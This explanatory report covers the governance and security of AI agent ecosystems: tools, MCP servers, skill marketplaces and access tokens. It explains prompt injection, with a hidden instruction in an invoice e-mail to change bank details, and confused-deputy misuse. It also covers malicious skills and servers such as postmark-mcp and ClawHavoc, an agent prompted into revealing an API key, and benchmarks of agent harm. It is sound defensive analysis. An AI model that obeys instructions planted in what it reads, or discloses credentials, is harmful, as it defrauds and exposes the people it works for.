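# Governing AI agent ecosystems: tools, plugins, skill marketplaces and connected services

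## What surrounds an AI agent, and who controls each part?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions in other systems to reach a goal. While a chatbot answers a question, an agent can search a mailbox, edit a file or pay a bill, then take in the result and go on to the next step. Almost all of this happens through software around the model, much of it from companies and individuals who had no part in building the model or the agent. Governing an agent ecosystem means deciding who may supply those parts, who checks them, who can see what an agent does through them, and who can stop it.

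The parts around the model have multiplied because they are an easy place to add abilities. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) describe how developers since 2022 have looked for ability first in a model's weights (the numbers set by training), then in the text they gave the model to read, and now increasingly in stored memory, reusable instructions and standard connections to other software. Anyone can edit a page of instructions in an afternoon, while retraining a model takes money and specialists. An agent's powers can therefore change without anyone touching the model.

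### One invoice, from request to ledger

A hypothetical finance team uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. On Monday, a clerk types a request for it to enter the invoices that arrived by e-mail the previous week.

The request goes first to the host, the application that runs the model, gives it tools and carries out its tool calls. Engineers often call the host the harness. A tool is an operation that an agent can call, such as a search, a file edit or a payment. The host combines the clerk's request, the company's standing instructions and a list of the available tools into a text for the model. The list includes each tool's name, a description and a specification of its inputs. Suppose one tool searches the mailbox and another creates a bill in the company's accounts.

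The model responds with a structured request to search the mailbox for last week's dates, but the search has not run yet. "The model never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic for developers who build on its Claude models. The host runs the search and adds the result to the conversation as text. The model then produces its next request, and the cycle repeats until it stops requesting tools. For a few tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic instead runs the operations on its own servers. Several operations can finish before the customer's application receives any response, which matters for anyone who wants to watch each step.

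The search finds an e-mail from a paper supplier with a bill for 1,240 euros. The team has installed a skill for this kind of work. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent uses to do a particular kind of task. A freelance bookkeeper wrote this one, and the team found it on a marketplace, a public catalogue from which users install components (skills and similar items that third parties supply). The task matches the skill's description, so the host loads the full instructions for the model to read. The instructions are to check the supplier against the approved list, book paper under office supplies, and leave any bill above 5,000 euros as a draft.

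The model now requests the second tool, with the supplier, the amount, the due date and the account code filled in. That tool runs on a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to hosts, which in this case is run by a small integration firm. Host and server communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used standard by which hosts find and call tools on separate servers. Before it sends the call, the host may ask the clerk to confirm. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but leaves the form of the confirmation to each host. The company may also have placed a gateway between its agents and the tools, which can log, allow or block each call.

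Finally, the call needs an access token, a credential that lets software use an account within a stated scope and for a limited time. The finance manager granted this one weeks ago by logging in to the accounting service and clicking "allow". (Often there are two tokens, one that admits the host to the tool server and another that admits the server to the accounting service.) If the scope covers new bills, the service records a debt of 1,240 euros and returns a bill number, which travels back through the server and the host to the model and then to the clerk. The service has checked the token, but it cannot verify that the clerk wanted this bill or that the paper supplier sent the e-mail.

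### Skills are read, tools are called

The bookkeeper's skill and the bill-creating tool look alike in a catalogue but need quite different checks. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open format that Anthropic first developed and many agent products now support, requires only one text file for a skill, with a name, a description and instructions in any form. Hosts load skills in stages. They give the model the name and description of every installed skill at the start of each session, add the full instructions when a task matches, and load scripts or reference files only when needed.

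The bookkeeper's description is therefore in the model's context even on days when nobody mentions an invoice. Publishers have noticed that this placement is valuable. *@SKILLS* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found publishers padding their descriptions with conditions for when an agent should pick the skill. The main skill from the payment company Stripe has roughly 150 words of these conditions.

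*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, formally defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy that picks the next action from what the agent has observed and done so far, T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface (name, inputs, outputs) through which other software can invoke it. In the invoice skill, C is roughly "a supplier invoice has arrived", π is the set of bookkeeping rules, and T is "the bill is posted or saved as a draft". A tool also has an interface, but it makes no decisions of its own. It takes one call and returns one result. Skills on the market can be less complete than this definition, because the published format doesn't require authors to write a stopping condition.

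Jiang and colleagues list permissions as the means of controlling tools. For skills, they list where the skill came from, how far the deployer trusts it and whether it runs isolated from other systems. The controls differ because a skill's instructions take effect through tools that the agent may already use. In the example, the company can switch off a payment tool, but it has no comparable switch for a sentence in the skill that reads "treat this supplier as already approved". The distinction between tools and skills is less clear for scripts, which the agent can run, and for an experimental field in the skill format, where the author lists tools that should run without further approval. Support for that field varies between hosts.

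Many hosts also offer plugins, installable bundles that can hold several components. Yin and colleagues found that a plugin contains skills in one agent product, is a separate category from skills in another, and is one of seven kinds of extension in a third. A company rule against "unapproved plugins" would therefore cover different things in each product. Yin and colleagues also counted 56,804 public skills in 1,133 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub in a July 2026 crawl.

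### Six parties, six partial views

Six kinds of party were involved in that bill. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts an agent to use, here the finance team's company.

| Party | In the example | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | Everything the host sends to the model, if the developer also runs the model on its servers; otherwise nothing | The model's training and the versions on offer |
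| Host developer | The maker of the agent application | The whole exchange, if the application runs on its servers or reports back to it | How the loop runs, which actions need approval by default, what the application logs |
| Component publisher | The bookkeeper; the firm that runs the tool server | The bookkeeper usually sees nothing after installation; the firm sees each call to its server and the inputs | The next version of the skill; the server's tools, descriptions and code, at any time |
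| Marketplace operator | The catalogue that listed the skill | The published files, the publisher's account, the downloads | What it lists, ranks, labels or removes |
| Deployer | The finance team's company | Its own settings and whatever logs the host, gateway and accounting service provide | Which components it installs, what the agent may do unasked, how wide a token it grants |
| Operator of the outside service | The accounting company | The incoming call, the token, its own records | Which scopes it offers, how many calls it accepts, whether a token still works |

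Some of these blind spots are deliberate. Under the Model Context Protocol's design principles, the full conversation stays with the host, and a tool server receives only the information it needs and cannot see into other servers. This keeps the integration firm from reading the company's e-mail, but it also means the firm sees only "create a bill, 1,240 euros" and cannot tell whether the bill is unusual.

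The host has the fullest view, but it receives only a result from the server, with no account of how the server produced it. The Australian Signals Directorate's 2026 guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with five other cyber-security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that tools may act outside what an agent's operator monitors.

One company can hold several of these roles. Anthropic trains Claude, makes the hosts Claude Code and Claude Cowork, runs some tools, and created MCP before donating it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. By contrast, someone who runs a downloaded model in an open-source host at home is the deployer, and the model's developer sees nothing of what the agent does.

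Of the six, the deployer usually has the most control over how much damage is possible. According to the agencies' guidance, the privileges an organisation gives an agent directly determine the risk the agent can introduce. In one of its scenarios, which is close to the invoice case, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts to avoid friction. The company reviews those permissions only once, at launch, and later finds that an intruder who got into one minor tool has gained all of them.

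### Why testing the model is not enough

Developers test models heavily before release, but Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) argues that a good result does not carry over to every agent that uses the model. The post divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment (where the agent runs and what it can reach), and holds that a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can undo good training. As a model developer, Anthropic has an interest in spreading responsibility, but Liu (2026) comes to the same view in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, and concludes that evaluations should test the model together with its harness.

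Part of the reason is that conventional model tests grade only the model's answers. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, points out that the model in such a test cannot alter a file or change a permission. Sensible advice about invoices is therefore little evidence of what the model will do with a live access token for the ledger.

The best direct evidence comes from experiments that hold the model fixed and swap the host. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, built 128 test cases, each pairing an ordinary task with a hostile instruction hidden in material that the agent would meet along the way. They ran four models in three open-source hosts and measured how often the hidden instruction got its way:

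| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |

GLM-5.2 finished more than 92% of the ordinary tasks in every host, so the attacks' low success rate against it in Nanobot isn't due to the model failing to act. No ranking of hosts holds for every model, since moving from OpenClaw to Hermes cut the attacks' success against GLM-5.2 by more than half but raised it against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model still matters a good deal. Kimi K2.6 did badly in every host, and a test of the model alone might well have caught that. An AI model, GPT-5.4, graded all the runs, and grading errors could explain gaps of a few points but are unlikely to explain a fall from 54.7% to 12.6%.

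*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses programs instead of AI graders to establish whether an agent caused harm, by inspecting files, databases and server logs. Each of its 212 risky coding tasks has a harmless twin, so that an agent too weak to do the work earns no credit for safety. Across 51 combinations of model and host, agents of similar competence differed widely in safety. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code completed 92.0% of the twins but caused verified harm on 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted. Better models may not make the host irrelevant, since the choice of host affected the safety of strong models more than that of weak ones, which were vulnerable in every host.

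The host also affects what a model can achieve. On *WildClawBench*, a set of 60 long tasks with real tools (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026), changing only the host moved one model's score by up to 18 points. A developer who tests for dangerous abilities in a weak host may therefore underestimate the model.

Permissions matter because they limit which resources an agent can act on. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) found that agents fail more often by applying a reasonable tool to the wrong resource, or to one they have no authority to use, than by choosing an obviously inappropriate tool, which is rare. A likely mistake for the finance agent is to make a correct call to create a bill, but in a sister company's ledger. Whether it can make that mistake depends on the scope of its token, which no test of the model covers.

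Even a test of the whole assembly goes out of date as its parts change. MCP allows a server's list of tools to change over time and to vary with a token's scopes, so a test with a narrow token may miss tools that a wider one unlocks. A server that supports change notices should send them to subscribed hosts, but the standard does not require it. Skills can also change. The delivery system that Yin and colleagues propose checks a followed skill's source at each use and fetches the new text if the author has changed it. It deliberately offers no way to pin a version, though users can save a copy. The six agencies advise deployers to evaluate agents under changes in tools, models and access, and to keep an approved list of tools and versions. Such a list gives weaker protection on a remote tool server, because the operator can replace the code behind a tool without changing its name, description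 or version number.

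## How can a tool, skill or connected service lead an agent to cause harm?

A false bill can reach the finance team's ledger even if the model, the host and the accounting service all work as intended. An attacker needs only one of several methods, most of which are older than AI agents: supplying a bad component, tampering with a good one, planting text where the agent will read it, or stealing a credential.

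### Components that mislead

The simplest method is to publish a component under a name that people mistake for another. OSV, a public database of malicious packages, lists one called mcp-server-postgres (*MAL-2026-5481*, 2026) on npm, the main catalogue of JavaScript code. It imitated the official tool server for the database program Postgres. As soon as someone installed it, it sent details of their computer to an outside address, before any agent had used it. The owner of the real name and the catalogue's operator are best placed to spot an imitation, though a deployer can avoid one by starting from the real publisher's website. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant without imitation, in which a language model writing a skill's scripts may invent a plausible package name, which an attacker then registers.

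A component's description can also be misleading even when its name is accurate. The publisher writes the description, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Since hosts load every installed skill's description at the start of a session, an instruction hidden in a description can take effect even if the agent never uses the skill. A reviewer who skims the description and studies only the main text can miss the instruction.

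A component's description does not limit what the component can do. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, notes that tool servers declare the form of their inputs and outputs but not the resources they need. A server described as a file search tool could therefore also run other commands. A marketplace operator or deployer would have to inspect the code, or run it and watch what it does, to discover this.

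Even a careful check covers only the version that the deployer saw. Li and colleagues express this problem in set notation, where A is all the actions open to the agent and D is the actions that a skill declares. The user approves the skill with D in mind, but the skill can then direct the agent to do anything in A. The approval also stays in force when the author changes the skill's text. An attacker therefore gains A \ D, the actions that are open to the agent but not declared by the skill. For the bookkeeper's skill, D is reading invoices and posting bills, while A might include forwarding the whole mailbox. A host can shrink A by isolating the skill or by asking before each sensitive call, but the skill format requires neither.

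A skill's behaviour can also change without any edit to its files if it tells the agent to fetch further instructions from a web page. A survey cited by Li and colleagues found references to untrusted outside instructions in 17,822 of 142,836 published skills, about one in eight.

### One added line in an e-mail tool

In September 2025 the security company Koi found what it called the first malicious MCP server in real use. The server imitated a product of Postmark, a service that companies use to send e-mail from their software. Postmark had put the code for an official MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm, where a developer uploaded a copy as "postmark-mcp". The first fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing e-mail to the developer's server.

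The number of victims is uncertain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that the tool copied 3,000 to 15,000 e-mails a day from 300 organisations. Paubox, an e-mail security company, puts total downloads at 1,643, only slightly more than Koi's figure for a single week. Koi's account also suggests that the tool had earned trust over months, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. Two days is little time to earn a reputation, so users may have relied more on Postmark's name.

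The agents had no sign of trouble because the tool sent each message as they had asked. A deployer who compared the two versions would have seen the new line, and anyone who searched their e-mail logs could have found the extra recipient. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies on users' machines kept working. Postmark said it had no part in the package and told users to remove it, check their e-mail logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by e-mail.

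A slower version of the same attack became public in 2026, in an add-on for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* reported that the add-on had been stealing developers' tokens for a month. According to Dataconomy, the malicious code appeared about a month after the add-on's first release. The stolen tokens included non-expiring refresh tokens, which software uses to obtain new access tokens.

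### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An ordinary e-mail can lead an agent to cause harm even when every component is sound. Suppose an e-mailed invoice contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to change the supplier's bank details. The mail tool returns the text, and the model may treat the instruction as part of its job. This is prompt injection, where someone places text in material an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction.

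*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own commands separately from the user's data, so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives a single run of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of one) regardless of who wrote the earlier ones.

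Developers can train models to prioritize developers' instructions over any in the data. They can also mark outside text as data or try to detect attacks. These measures reduce the risk, but David C argues that they may never remove it entirely. Filters for known phrases are especially weak, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

The article's main advice is to use ordinary code outside the model to limit what a successful attack can do. It recommends a rule from an online discussion between two developers that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. While handling a supplier's e-mail, the invoice agent could then do only what a supplier can do, which is to submit a bill for someone else to approve. That would stop the change of bank details. It would also make the agent much less useful to the finance team, which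 installed it so that nobody would have to approve every bill.

The clerk could catch the attack if the host asked for confirmation and displayed the new bank details. The deployer could find the hidden line afterwards if the host had kept the full text. The accounting service would have received only a valid request. David C adds that attackers will probably need several attempts to get the wording right, so failed tool calls can be an early warning.

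### The confused deputy

Prompt injection is dangerous because the agent has powers that the attacker lacks. Security engineers call a trusted program a confused deputy when someone without authority tricks it into using its own. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* explained the idea with a lightly altered story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler for debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

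Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's request, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give the compiler.

The finance agent takes direction from more sources than that compiler. It uses the manager's token, takes requests from the clerk, follows the bookkeeper's skill and reads whatever suppliers write. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the risk and the damage. That seems right for the model itself, but Hardy's remedy can still help in the code around it. A host could give the agent a reference that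 allows only a draft bill from one supplier.

An agent can become a confused deputy even when its input contains no hidden text. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors, an insider who is not in the IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes the logs. The file system could check only the agent's permissions, but the host could have refused the request if it had checked who made it. Tool servers can also be confused deputies. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the risk for servers that act as intermediaries to outside services, where attackers may exploit stolen authorisation codes.

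### Stolen access tokens

A thief who has an agent's credentials can use its access without tricking the agent. Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, owned by the software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their sales records, and Drift held the access tokens for those connections. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report Google's finding that an intruder used the tokens from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and cloud credentials. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that the company knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. According to The Hacker News (2025), 22 companies had confirmed by early September that the breach affected them.

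The intruder had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June, The Record reported, and later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Salesloft had the first chance to notice the intruder, who had added a guest user on GitHub. Salesforce customers could check their own event logs for unusual activity by the Drift connection.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace. But on 28 August Google confirmed that the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's e-mail integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Trend Micro reports that in a similar theft in March 2026, an attacker took tokens from the AI tool Context.ai, used one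 to enter the Google account of an employee at the software company Vercel, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems.

In October 2026 an intruder gained access to provider keys, a different kind of credential. These keys let software use a company's AI models and charge the usage to the customer's account. Teams can store them in Console, a web service that OpenCode offers separately from its coding agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that the intruder entered an old Console system on 16 October, while OpenCode was retiring it. The company said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, whom it e-mailed the next morning. According to Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés*, OpenCode did not disclose how many accounts were affected or how the intruder got in.

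Some developers received spending alerts or found charges they had not made. UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, mentions sums of hundreds of dollars and a few above $1,000. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they considered compromised, and OpenAI returned credits to its customers. OpenCode called the incident a large-scale distillation attack, meaning someone was using the models' answers to train another model, but nobody has proved that the thieves used the keys for that. Affected users had to revoke their keys at each provider, because deleting a key from Console leaves it valid.

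### Why the log looks normal

Suppose a false bill for 4,900 euros turns up in the finance team's ledger. The accounting service has logged a valid token and a permitted operation. The log would look the same whether the clerk had asked for the bill, a hidden line in an e-mail had prompted it, or the skill's author had changed the rules the day before. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the text the model read and the version of the skill it used, which the host may or may not have kept.

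In a procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors, an intruder who got in through a minor tool can change contracts and approve payments. Other agents rely on the procurement agent and trust its actions. No alert goes off, and the audit logs "appear legitimate" because a trusted agent carried out each step.

That scenario is invented, but METR, which evaluates AI models, had a similar experience in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes how an attacker prompted an agent to reveal a provider key and then used the key for three weeks. METR found the theft hard to distinguish from its researchers' work because they routinely generate so much model traffic.

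An attack through a hijacked agent can be harder to trace than one that uses stolen tokens. The Drift intruder, who used stolen tokens, deleted the records of some queries, but Salesforce's logs survived, and Google could publish the network addresses behind the attack. A hijacked agent sends its calls from the usual host, under the usual account. Replaying the task may not show what happened, since an agent can respond differently to the same prompt. Where several agents share a job, each may leave only part of the record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors also note that full logs can be too long and repetitive to search easily.

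### What is new about plain language

Much of this is ordinary software supply-chain risk. Look-alike packages and malicious updates have been a problem in catalogues such as npm for years, and Bhardwaj argues that skill catalogues have the same problems with broader privileges. The postmark-mcp, Drift and OpenCode cases all fit this pattern. The postmark-mcp attack needed one line of code, and the other two needed stolen credentials. The ClawHavoc campaign, which spread password-stealing software through marketplace skills in early 2026, also relied on a familiar method, malicious scripts.

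A written instruction can make an agent cause damage that once required code. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which three lines of text in a skill file were enough to redirect an agent. A scanner can look for code that sends files to an unfamiliar server, but an instruction such as "treat this supplier as already approved" may be sensible in one company and fraudulent in another. Judging the instruction requires knowing what the skill is supposed to do, and the short description that comes with a skill is too vague to establish that.

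Earlier designs left less room for such sentences. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, limited the model to a declared set of operations with fixed types of input. MCP still has typed inputs, while skills use free text so that people who cannot program can write them. Li and colleagues rate plugins as safe by design in separating instructions from data. This seems generous, since a plugin's results also went back to the model as text, which could contain hidden instructions.

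Among these incidents, the METR theft comes closest to a plain-language attack, because the attacker obtained the key by asking an agent for it. Larger examples may be scarce partly because they are harder for investigators to find, since malicious code stays in the package but a hidden sentence may disappear with an unsaved conversation. David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, even though SQL injection, unlike plain-language attacks, had a complete fix.

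## How well do skill marketplaces check what they list?

A marketplace operator can inspect a skill and see what else the same account has uploaded, so careful checks could stop a password stealer before anyone installs it. Much of the evidence on how well such checks work comes from ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Researchers have examined ClawHub repeatedly since attackers flooded it with malicious skills in January 2026.

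### ClawHavoc

OpenClaw went viral in early 2026, and its users share skills through ClawHub. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account, hightower6eu.

Most of the skills were advertised as something popular, such as a cryptocurrency tracker, a YouTube summariser or a link to Gmail. Their long, professional-looking documentation included instructions to first install a helper program, which was malware. On a Mac it collected saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and chat logs. The attack didn't require a fault in the agent, since users could follow the instructions by hand. A few skills worked differently. One, listed as a weather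 tool, sent the agent's configuration file, which held keys to paid AI services, to an outside address.

Oren Yomtov of Koi, the company that had exposed postmark-mcp, found the campaign with the help of an OpenClaw agent he used for work. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports that he and the agent audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Yomtov confirmed 341 as malicious, 335 of them from one campaign.

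Other counts differ because they cover different things. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-checking service, had found 314 malicious skills from hightower6eu alone by early February. Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages from twelve accounts as of 5 February, but it searched ClawHub's upload history, including packages that the site had already removed. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a catalogue of more than 10,700. That was more than double its first count, but the share of skills that were malicious had dropped from about 12% to under 8%.

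ClawHub's maintainers announced on 3 February that they had removed the reported skills by hand. Two days later, Antiy found 60 packages from one account still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. Not every download led to a theft, because victims of the main campaign also had to run the helper program. Two accounts had uploaded 90% of the packages Antiy counted, so even a simple limit on uploads per account would have slowed the attackers until they registered more accounts.

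### What ClawHub changed

OpenClaw's founder quickly added a report button, and ClawHub began to hide any skill that three different users had reported. Later in February, it started sending every skill to VirusTotal, which combines the results of dozens of antivirus engines and also has an AI model read the whole package. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported that ClawHub automatically approved skills rated benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones. It re-scanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw called the scans "not a silver bullet" because they could miss harmful instructions in plain language.

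Harmful skills still got through. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five that ClawHub had left available between February and May. Two used the same fake-prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc. ClawHub's checks had passed one of these and given no verdict on the other. A third skill hid its malware in a file too large for many scanners to process.

The other two contained no malware. One told agents to answer financial questions from a list of products on the publisher's website, with links that earned the publisher commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency to create demand for a token that the publisher would buy first at the lowest price. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. Five cases don't give a failure rate, and Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills. But even better file scanning can't fully check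 a skill like the commission scheme, because the publisher could change the product list on its own site at any time.

By late November 2026 ClawHub's rules were much stricter. In February a skill went live while the scan was still running, but under OpenClaw's *Publishing* guide a new release now stays out of search and downloads until it passes the automated checks. OpenClaw also bans hidden installation requirements and bulk publishing of low-effort listings, and both bans would cover much of ClawHavoc. Publishers can no longer give their own skills topic labels such as "official", "verified" or "trusted". Each listing carries an audit label. The best one, Pass, means by OpenClaw's definition that the audit found no visible issue above low risk.

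### Three scanners, three answers

Automated scanners matter so much on ClawHub because users leave little sign of having reviewed the skills. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared copies of the catalogue from different dates and found it had grown from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in the 91 days to 22 June. Of those, 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment. Yet 85% of the skills whose text they could read contained signs of privileged actions, such as running commands, using the network or handling credentials. Popularity was a poor substitute for review, since downloads, stars and number of versions did not reliably predict even which skills would still be on the site three weeks later.

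ClawHub showed results from three scanners. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware. A static analyser compares text and code with a list of suspicious patterns without running anything. The third scanner uses a language model to judge the skill. Xiong and Zhang found that the scanners disagreed on 38% of the skills that all three had rated (23,702 of 61,990). Only 446 were flagged by all three.

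*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 67,453 skills from a snapshot of 31 May. Its AI-based scanner was SkillSpector, from the chip company NVIDIA. At least one of the three scanners flagged just over half of the skills, but 81.9% of those were flagged by only one, and all three flagged just 0.69% of the catalogue. Most of the paper's authors work for OpenClaw's foundation or NVIDIA, which gives them an interest in presenting the disagreement as useful, but their data support their argument that the scanners inspect different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally labelled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14, because SkillSpector examines instructions and declared powers and often cannot detect harmful code in the bundled files.

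Those 206 labels can't be used to determine which scanner is right, because an AI model, nearly always GPT-5.5, produced them after seeing the scanners' results. Xiong and Zhang therefore compared the scanners with human judgement. They could match only 276 skills exactly to archived files from 20 March, and drew 180 of these for review. Two people with several years' experience labelled the skills independently, without seeing the scanners' output, and then resolved their disagreements by discussion. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that warranted human review, which is a much lower bar than proven malice.

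The AI scanner flagged 61.06% of the skills that warranted review (its sensitivity), compared with 25.11% for VirusTotal and 21.67% for static analysis. Static analysis correctly left 95.38% of the other skills unflagged (its specificity), compared with 84.54% for VirusTotal and 81.28% for the AI scanner. The reviewers wanted a closer look at about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. These rates describe the 276 skills, which had not changed since March and may differ from the rest of the catalogue.

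### A hundred harmful skills among 10,000

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are harmful, and each scanner performs as it did in that test. Suppose also that a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flagged skill. The table gives the results, with a last row for a marketplace that runs all three scanners and reviews anything that at least one of them flags. (The combined rates follow from the published figures: about 65% sensitivity and 69% specificity.)

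| Scanner | Harmful skills found | Harmful skills missed | False alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scanner | 61 | 39 | 1,853 | 319 hours |
| VirusTotal | 25 | 75 | 1,531 | 259 hours |
| Static analysis | 22 | 78 | 457 | 80 hours |
| Any of the three | 65 | 35 | about 3,050 | about 520 hours |

Even the AI scanner would leave 39 harmful skills on the site, and only about one in 31 of the skills it flagged would be harmful. Most flags would be false alarms because harmless skills outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. Adding the other two scanners would catch four more harmful skills but produce about 1,200 more false alarms.

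The example is approximate and may understate or overstate how well scanners perform. Scanners may detect known malware better than the vaguer concerns that the human reviewers flagged. But many skills that warrant review are not malicious, so a marketplace screening only for malicious skills would get more false alarms than the table indicates. On ClawHub, the AI scanner flagged 22,863 skills, more than a third of the catalogue, and classified only one as malicious.

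Reviewing those 22,863 skills at ten minutes each would take about 3,800 hours, or roughly a year for two people working full time. That is a lot of work for an open-source project, but feasible. Koc and colleagues found that the main text of a typical suspicious skill is about 5,600 characters long, which a person can read in a few minutes. Bundled scripts would take longer, and reviewers would also have to check new versions as they came out.

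### How many flagged skills are malicious?

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) suspected that most flags were false alarms. They collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, and selected those that both a Cisco scanner and their own AI analyser rated high risk. For 2,887 of these, they had an AI model examine the surrounding GitHub project. A skill that runs commands on a server looks alarming by itself but makes sense inside a server-management project. After this check, only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

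This is good evidence that scanners overstate how many skills are malicious, but 0.52% is probably too low. The final step assessed whether the project as a whole looked suspicious, so a harmful skill in a respectable project would pass. To save money, the model was given at most 200 lines from the skill and the project's introduction, plus 100 lines from each of up to three other files. Two researchers checked a small sample by hand and judged all 18 available projects benign, which is still compatible with up to about 15% of projects being malicious. The test also excluded ClawHub, the marketplace where ClawHavoc took place, because its listings have no linked GitHub project.

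In *Beyond Maliciousness* (October 2026), Pandey, Singh and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp, leaving out the most and least popular. An AI model read every file, and an agent then ran nearly all the skills in an isolated environment. The system rated 338 skills, or 5.4%, as malicious or suspicious. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly offered as hacking tools, which some marketplaces might choose to allow.

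Human readers read 140 of the skills rated benign and found no missed threats. Statistically, that puts the share of missed threats among benign-rated skills below about 2.1%, so the full sample could still contain up to about 125. Pandey and colleagues had not finished checking the flagged skills, so nobody knows how many of the 338 are false alarms. Most of the team works for the company that operates the scanner. When they re-scanned 89 skills, the verdict stayed the same only 84% of the time.

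The clean result for 140 skills may seem to contradict Xiong and Zhang, whose reviewers had concerns about 24% of unflagged skills. But a skill can handle a password carelessly, and so warrant review, without its author intending any harm. Published rates of "bad" skills vary enormously for the same reason:

| Share | Skills covered | What counts as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 46.8% | ClawHub, March 2026 | A flag from ClawHub's own scans, as Holzbauer and colleagues report |
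| 11.9% | All of ClawHub, about 1 February 2026 | A Koi researcher confirmed malice |
| 5.4% | 6,309 skills on two marketplaces, July and August 2026 | An AI threat score above a set level, in the study by Pandey and colleagues |
| 0.3% | 67,453 skills on ClawHub, 31 May 2026 | ClawHub's final verdict was "malicious", in the data of Koc and colleagues |

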